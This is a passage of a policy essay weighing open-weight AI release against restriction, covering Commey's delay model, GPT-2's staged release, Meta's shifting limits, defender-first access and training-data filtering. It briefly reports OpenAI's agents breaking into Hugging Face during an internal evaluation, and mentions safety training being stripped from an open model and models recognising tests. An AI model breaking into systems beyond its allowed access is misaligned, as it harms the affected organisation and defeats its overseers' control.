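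*Position* (2025) claims that safety methods transfer reliably from small models to large ones, and proposes that the law require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. The September study is a reason for caution, because if large models recognise tests by different clues, a method that fools a small model may not fool a large one.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* contrasts two views of how safety research advances. If safety research depends on frontier models, important results should appear soon after new capabilities do, mostly in frontier laboratories that work on closed models. If it doesn't, researchers outside those laboratories should keep making important discoveries on open models that are years behind. The second view supports open weights in general, but gives little reason to release the newest ones. The first view makes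 access to frontier models more valuable, though a laboratory could give selected researchers access without releasing the models publicly.

### Deep access without public release

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) worked with the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. A laboratory could go further and let researchers fine-tune an unreleased model, read and change its activations, or use a version that does not refuse requests, all on the laboratory's own machines. The table compares this with other kinds of access.

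| Research task | Ordinary hosted access | Deep access for selected researchers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes, within the rules of the service | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | Sometimes, with limits | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Read or change activations | Generally no | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Let any other group repeat the experiment | While the same model is available | Only groups that the developer admits | Yes, if they have the hardware |
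| Repeat the training | No | Only with the data and code | Only with the data and code |

Deep access could therefore supply most of the technical benefits of open weights, and for the largest models it could include hardware that many researchers lack. But outsiders would still depend on the company they are checking. The company chooses who gets access, and a student with an unusual idea probably won't. It can also end the arrangement, and researchers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. Evaluators may get less access than the company promised, which is Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI.

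The better this alternative works, the less danger is worth accepting for the sake of open weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is very uncertain and rests mostly on a small chance of a pandemic. The author still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights help outside safety research and make society more aware of AI. Both reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author puts at roughly 30%. But the post adds that these benefits would be "substantially lower" if companies gave safety researchers better access, which would weaken the case for releasing such dangerous models.

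### Independence from a single supplier

Open weights also let people use AI without a supplier's continuing permission. This helped Hugging Face's staff investigate an attack when the safeguards on hosted models blocked their work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

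Hugging Face recommends that other defenders have such a model ready before an attack, but says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Suppliers could also fix this problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted service. The teams would still have to send their data to the supplier and rely on the service staying available.

Universities also have practical reasons to avoid depending on one AI supplier. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) lists lower costs, control over data, and hardware that physicists can also use for other calculations. It also warns that open models are less useful for theoretical physics and lag the frontier by perhaps six months to a year, so institutions that allowed only open models would put their theorists at a disadvantage.

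### Knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published research fits this description well. A laboratory that shares a better training method can still use it, and others don't have to spend money rediscovering it. They can also build on it in ways the first laboratory never considered.

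This argument applies less well to model weights, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. But open weights spare users the cost of developing a leading model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions could miss out on the benefits of AI.

Open science also makes it hard to keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them, which complicates the argument for it. The report says that the benefits of openness may outweigh this added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. That position is closer to conditional openness than to openness at every capability level.

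### The letter of July 2026

Many of these arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Nvidia and other companies published on 24 July 2026. Four days earlier, news emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. In the letter, which doesn't mention China, the companies ask Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and training data.

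Nvidia and the letter's other signatories concede that release is irreversible and call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", but deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, a broad community can find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

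This is a good argument against relying only on closed models, but it doesn't establish that releasing any particular model makes people safer. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can read source code and often see how to repair it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Even when researchers find a safeguard that works, someone who wants to misuse the model can keep using the old copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about research on such safeguards but says that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop them. Amodei doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

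The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and do not want governments to assume that closed systems are safer. The letter doesn't say what counts as a demonstration. If it takes an actual attack, the protections will come after the weights have spread. If a controlled test that shows a serious danger is enough, a government could require tests before release, which is close to what Amodei wants.

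Its first version had 25 signatories, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison put the total at 235 companies by 2 August. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which had led the effort, but not Anthropic.

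Most of the signatories had something to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it benefits when more people use them. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. Anthropic had commercial reasons not to sign, since cheap open models compete with the models it sells access to. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they make the 235 signatures much weaker evidence than 235 independent judgements. Signing also didn't commit anyone to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could support open weights while keeping their best models closed.

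### Howard and the "Age of Dislightenment"

The idea that rules should address actual harms is older than the letter. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, defended it against a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps licences to develop them. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that such rules could bring about the disaster they were meant to prevent:

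1. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm.
2. If the law demands a guarantee anyway, companies have to keep the model to themselves and offer the public only a narrow, controlled service.
3. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone who wants power will try to get a full model. They may train one, steal one, or take over the company or agency that controls it.
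5. The most powerful technology then belongs to the rich and the ruthless, and the rest of society can't protect itself.

Howard called this outcome the Dislightenment, a reversal of the Enlightenment's bet on giving everyone education and the vote. He preferred regulating risky uses of AI, holding people liable for the harm they do with it, and making them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. For example, he thought that securing DNA printers against people using AI to make pathogens would take much less work than controlling the world's computers. He also expected most people to use open models to create and protect, so experts everywhere could help counter threats.

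He argued that strict controls are unnecessary if AI's abilities level off, and that they concentrate too much power if those abilities keep growing until AI is the most powerful technology in history. This argument leaves out a model that could help a small group kill many people but would not let its owner dominate society. Wide access to such a model would carry a serious risk, and the danger of concentrated power would be smaller than the one he feared.

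Events have also weakened Howard's argument that developing a model, unlike using it, can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Howard could reply that an evaluation is a use, but then rules about use also have to apply inside the laboratory, before any release. He also thought there was time to learn before regulating, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. After the progress of the past three years, few people would want to base a policy on that figure.

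### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast non-proliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience includes preparing for shocks, such as the theft of a model's weights, so that they are less likely to lead to harm and any harm that follows is limited.

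Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also consider it brittle, since one leak or technical breakthrough could defeat it while everyone else is unprepared. If many products rely on the same few models, attackers can exploit one weakness in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that when only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

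Many of the measures the two researchers recommend don't depend on a view about how powerful AI will become. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, funding for research on risks and help for defenders who adopt AI. By contrast, they admit that open model releases would help if AI develops like other technologies but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously with open releases and being ready to change course.

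Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) to show how difficult enforcement would be. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium provided a bottleneck that AI lacks. They estimate that restrictions on AI can delay wide access by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would need increasingly harsh powers, including control over what researchers may publish.

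Kapoor and Narayanan find a better precedent in the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it unusual inputs, have long outperformed people and are free to download. Defenders have used them to make software safer. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

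These are good reasons to invest in resilience, but they aren't always reasons to release a model's weights. A government can screen DNA orders and secure hospital computers while frontier models stay closed. The stronger link between resilience and openness is political. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems.

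A few months' delay might also be worth having if defenders used it well. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But they say the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires, because many agencies would have to cooperate and Congress would have to provide the money. Until that improves, a developer that releases a dangerous model can't assume the defences will be in place.

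## The case for openness up to a limit

Someone can accept most of the arguments for open science and still think a few models are too dangerous to release. Under conditional openness, most research and models would stay open because few come near the limit.

Openness up to a limit appeals to people who are unsure how dangerous AI will become. They don't have to give up the benefits of today's open models because of what later ones may do, or promise to release those later models whatever they can do.

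But waiting for evidence only works if someone notices the danger in time. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to recognise a dangerous capability before release and then be willing to give up the customers or goodwill that the release would have brought. Conditional openness therefore includes a promise about how developers will behave later, and OpenAI and Meta have both made versions of that promise.

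### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

This was more a forecast than a rule, since OpenAI named no capability that would make it stop publishing and no test for detecting one. It was more specific about competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

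### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019, with its language model GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs, though on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. The company cited the Charter and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a paper and a much smaller model instead.

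OpenAI called this an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects after each.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
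| February | 124 million | It feared deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | This version was much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research organisations studied the full GPT-2 model before its release. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, so this result measured a human and a model working together.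 OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious.

In November OpenAI drew a more reassuring conclusion from another Cornell survey. On a ten-point scale of credibility, people gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because the last increase was small. Comparing a model with the previous release is a reasonable way to judge what one more release adds, but a developer who always does this could pass a dangerous level in steps that each look minor.

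OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so this defence wasn't ready when the staged release ended. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model depended on what other developers did, and the people who reproduced GPT-2 included an undergraduate. By August several organisations had built systems that could train a model of the full size, but none had released one. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their larger models. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane stresses how much staged release depends on this kind of coordination.

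In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each level of capability. The GPT-2 case is good evidence that a laboratory can delay a release and learn from the delay, but weaker evidence that it will stop when it should, because OpenAI never found a reason to refuse the final release.

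OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and did not release the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, attributes such restrictions at large laboratories to concerns about both misuse and competition. It may therefore be hard to tell whether a company is keeping a promise to withhold a dangerous model or protecting its product.

### Meta's undefined limit

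Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar promise on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He said he strongly favoured open source but hadn't committed to releasing everything. Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract and said the question was which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the mitigations away, and gave the example of a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg conceded the point, though he expected most people to use the unmodified version. He was more worried about an untrustworthy government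 or company having much stronger AI than everyone else.

This exchange shows a problem with his test. Even if Meta can mitigate a harmful ability on its own servers, a determined user can remove the safeguards from an openly released model. Before an open release, Meta would therefore have to ask which abilities remain dangerous without those safeguards.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg made a fuller case for openness, writing that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes his view that judgements of harm should start from what people can already find on the internet. A year later he was more cautious, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no capability that had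 changed his mind. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he still expected Meta to lead in open source but not to release everything.

Meta's conduct doesn't show a clear limit either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to disclosing such assessments. It then kept the weights of a later model, Muse Spark, private. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark that can run on one consumer graphics card. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) reports that Meta also plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and describes this as a move away from its recent focus on paid, proprietary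 models. That suggests Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private at least partly for business reasons.

Zuckerberg plans to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This would make it harder for managers to decide each case by instinct. Outsiders would benefit more if Meta published the criteria before it had a model to judge, because they could then check whether the company followed them.

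### Testing instead of a category ban

In July 2026 Anthropic argued that the limit should depend on what a model can do, regardless of who makes it or how they release it. The mandatory tests Amodei proposed would apply only to sufficiently capable models, and he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He didn't think banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

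He gave biology as a reason to test before release. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving everyone the same model wouldn't give attackers and defenders an equal chance. But he presented this as a worry to be tested, and said that tests should also determine whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

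Because the tests would be mandatory, they would leave less to a company's own judgement than the promises from OpenAI and Meta do. But Amodei's post doesn't specify what result would block a release. The tests would also have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. Amodei thought this might be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

Applying the same tests to open and closed models could also understate the risk of the open ones. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers assess how others might fine-tune a model for misuse, as well as how it behaves at release. Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A fair test of an open-weight model therefore has to include an attempt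 to modify it, because many downloaded copies won't have the original safeguards.

The American government moved away from such testing in August. The Straits Times reported that two sources had told Reuters the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

### Arrangements between open and closed

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still share much else. Seger and colleagues think some highly capable models should stay closed "at least initially", and suggest staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI.

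These alternatives affect where the limit should be. Suppose open weights would bring benefits worth 100 and well-designed hosted access would bring 80 of them. Opening the weights would add only 20, so it would stop being worthwhile once the extra expected harm exceeded 20. If hosted access brought only 30, a developer could accept extra expected harm of up to 70. A laboratory that withholds weights and offers researchers poor access therefore loses benefits that better access would have preserved.

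*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors who publish unflattering results have less reason to fear losing access.

Under tiered access, the terms depend on the user as well as the model. Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

- **Learning** covers deliberately limited models for students and the public. Anyone could download these, and users could remain anonymous.
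- **Exploration** covers stronger models for research and development. Users would have to register, and checks on their identity and use would become stricter as capability rises.
- **Frontier** covers the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use, through a service that logs their activity and can cut them off.

A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier, so a developer couldn't avoid controls by calling a powerful autonomous system an educational tool. This rule is cautious, but one doubtful rating could prevent most people from using a useful model.

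Another possibility is to release older models after a delay. Developers would publish a model's weights once they had a better one, which would give defenders time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute observes that leading American laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals will distil them. The institute proposes scheduled releases, but the risk evaluations in its proposal matter more for safety than the schedule. A model that can help someone make a pathogen becomes safer to release only if defences have improved or people can already get the same help elsewhere.

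### Giving defenders a head start

In a defender-first release, selected defenders get a model before the wider public. This suits cybersecurity particularly well, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's maintainers fix it before an attacker finds it.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology and security companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, rather than to the public, for use in defensive work. Two months later it limited Mythos 5 to selected partners as well, so the restricted preview was not simply the first stage of a general release of the strongest model.

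When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's cyber capabilities instead of the whole model. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen that access over time. This approach gives ordinary users the model's other abilities sooner, but it depends on refusals that some users will try to get around. Anthropic avoided that problem with Mythos Preview by withholding the whole model from the public, including its other abilities.

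Both companies had to decide who counted as a defender. Large firms are easy to identify and maintain software that many people use, but small software projects and hospitals also need protection. A defender who applies for access in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face might have had to in July, may get it too late. These programmes therefore need to approve people in advance and include defenders beyond the developer's existing partners.

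Zuckerberg wants a similar advantage for governments. According to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026), he proposed in August that the US government should get advanced AI for a period before others do, so that it can strengthen critical systems. Companies would share unfinished versions during training. He also warned that delaying new models by even a month would endanger American leadership. Early sharing could give the government a head start without delaying releases, if an unfinished version can already find the flaws that the final model would find. If important abilities appear only late in training, the government would have much less time to prepare.

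### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers would need fewer restrictions if they could make a capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Zuckerberg mentioned this in 2024 as a possible answer to the threat of biological weapons. Unlike a model that has only been trained to refuse, a model that never learned the dangerous material can't reveal it unless an attacker first trains the model on it.

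In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with good documents could get around part of the protection. Results from models this small also may not hold at the frontier.

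Modular training tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. During training, text that the developer has labelled as dangerous changes only certain weights, which the developer then deletes from the published version. The developer could keep the complete model for approved researchers without paying to train two models. Amodei cited work on such methods by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising.

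Igor Shilov and colleagues tried one version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), aiming to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard method of making a trained model forget. That is encouraging, but seven times a small number of steps may still be manageable for a determined group.

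Both methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Much of the most dangerous biological knowledge is in a fairly narrow body of specialist text, which most users would never miss. Skill at cyberattacks, however, overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can analyse how a program handles memory and work out why it crashes has much of the ability needed to exploit the fault. Removing material on hacking from the model's training would leave most of that ability in place, and removing the programming knowledge as well would ruin the model for one of its main uses.

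Defenders need the same skill, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A model can also run an attack on a computer, read the error and try again, so it may recover techniques that its training data left out. In biology, it would usually have to wait for someone to do a laboratory experiment.

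## Whom withholding a model delays

Withholding a model's weights keeps them from both attackers and defenders. Either group can seek a comparable capability by using a rival's model, stealing a model or developing its own. If attackers succeed much sooner than defenders, withholding the model may leave defenders worse off than releasing it would.

### What a release gives each side

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. The same factors apply to model weights. Attackers gain little from a release if they would discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another anyway, or if they can't absorb and apply it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use what is released but not to produce it. Releasing weights adds to this group everyone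 who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

The same factors apply to defenders, who must also be able to deploy a fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks building by building. Publishing a flaw helps defenders much less when the fix is this expensive.

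Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They expected AI to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Much of the worry in 2026 is about attacks on software, which developers can fix, so the conclusion may not apply to today's models.

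Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open weights by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
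3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk the open weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They also found that earlier studies had often covered different steps, which partly explained why those studies disagreed.

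Shevlane and Dafoe advise each group to ask what decision about publishing it would want the whole field to make, and to leave out whether another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because others will soon do it anyway, but if every group reasons like this, they all publish.

### How quickly each group finds a substitute

Neither method gives a formula for weighing the answers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers one, using a mathematical model of three groups:

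- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can actively pursue substitutes.
- **Opportunistic attackers** mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- **Distributed defenders** include the many people and organisations that maintain software.

Commey assumes that under restriction, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In his baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years.

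Commey also applies a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year, which makes later years count for less. If the laboratory released the model immediately, both groups would have the capability for the whole period. Under restriction, each group has it for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that discounted time, where λ is the rate at which the group finds a substitute. In the baseline this fraction is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. It rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders.

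This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Commey calls his results elementary. They are useful because they show what someone arguing about delay would have to measure, and that an access advantage alone does not justify release, since release also helps people who would never have found a substitute.

At the baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute for the model after one year of restriction, compared with 50% for a defender and close to 100% for an opportunistic attacker, who hardly looks for one. Withholding therefore delays opportunistic attackers most and sophisticated adversaries least. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of attacker would do with the model and how much protection defenders would provide.

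Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, release can add more to adversaries' capability if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

### The reversal threshold

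In a simplified version of his model, Commey works out how fast sophisticated adversaries must be before open release becomes better than restriction:

1. Let *K* be the total discounted harm that these adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day.
2. Under restriction they do only λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm, where λ is their own rate. Release therefore adds *K* × (1 − λ/(λ + ρ)).
3. Let *G* be the net value of everything else that release changes. It includes the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse and the expected losses from being unable to recall the weights.
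4. Release is better if *G* is greater than the harm added in step 2.
5. Define θ (theta) as 1 − *G*/*K*, the share of *K* that the other effects of release don't offset. Release is then better if λ/(λ + ρ) is greater than θ.
6. Solving for λ gives the threshold: λ = ρ × θ/(1 − θ).

Suppose θ is 0.6, so that the other effects of release make up for 40% of the harm in *K*. With Commey's discount rate, the threshold is 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or 0.525 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.9 years. Release is better than restriction only if adversaries would take less time than that on average. The table shows how much the threshold depends on θ.

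| θ | Threshold rate per year | Adversaries' average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 11.4 years |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.3 years |
| 0.6 | 0.525 | 1.9 years |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| 0.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 months |

Sometimes there is no threshold between 0 and 1. If *G* is negative, perhaps because release would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse, θ is above 1 and restriction is better however fast sophisticated adversaries are. If *G* is larger than *K*, θ is below 0 and release is always better. Two people can therefore agree about how quickly China or a criminal gang will obtain a capability and still disagree about release. Someone who thinks a permanent public copy might contribute to human extinction will include a very large loss in *G*, and evidence about substitutes is unlikely to change their mind.

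In the extreme case, withholding a model does not delay a state at all because it already has an equivalent one, though it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction then has to be justified by its effect on the other people it stops.

### A nearly empty head start

A defender-first release might seem to solve the problem. But defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy protection at a rate μ and the private window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of this as:

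μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, a rate of 0.5 per year, while adversaries take three months to find a substitute, a rate of 4 per year. A one-year window then gives defenders only about an 11% chance of a head start. Even an unlimited window would barely raise that chance, because it can't exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or about 11%. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to about 20%. In this case, defenders would benefit much more from help with installing protection than from longer secrecy.

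At Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection, and a one-year window gives them a 70% chance of finishing in time. But some actual delays are much shorter. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. If defenders had used those two weeks as a head start, they would have had about a 9% chance of finishing in time at the baseline rates.

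### Which policy does best

In his full model, Commey compares four policies across 2,048 sets of assumptions. He varies 13 inputs, including the speed of each group, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access.

| Policy | How it works | Share of sets in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Anyone can download the model at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
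| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get the model, then everyone does | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | People use a hosted or gated model | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Anyone can download the model at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Safeguarded open release does well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards. In his baseline, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defensive work 13% less effective.

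These percentages depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose for his inputs, and they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access did best in only 7.7% of the sets. When he widened them, its share rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In 6.9% of the original sets, the result was close to a tie.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the result more than the speed of adversaries did. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of the sets in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to 12.9% in the fastest. The number of less capable attackers a public download would enable therefore matters more in this model than the foreign states that debates about release often concentrate on.

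Commey chose all these inputs to illustrate how the policies compare, and did not estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries or ordinary defenders need to obtain an adequate substitute, or how much harm opportunistic attackers would do with open weights. His model also assumes that the search times of sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders are independent, although a leak or a rival's release could give both a substitute on the same day.

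### How far open models trail

The closest available evidence is the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model of similar ability. *Open-weight models* collects estimates of this lag from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyber ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2.

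| Estimate | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
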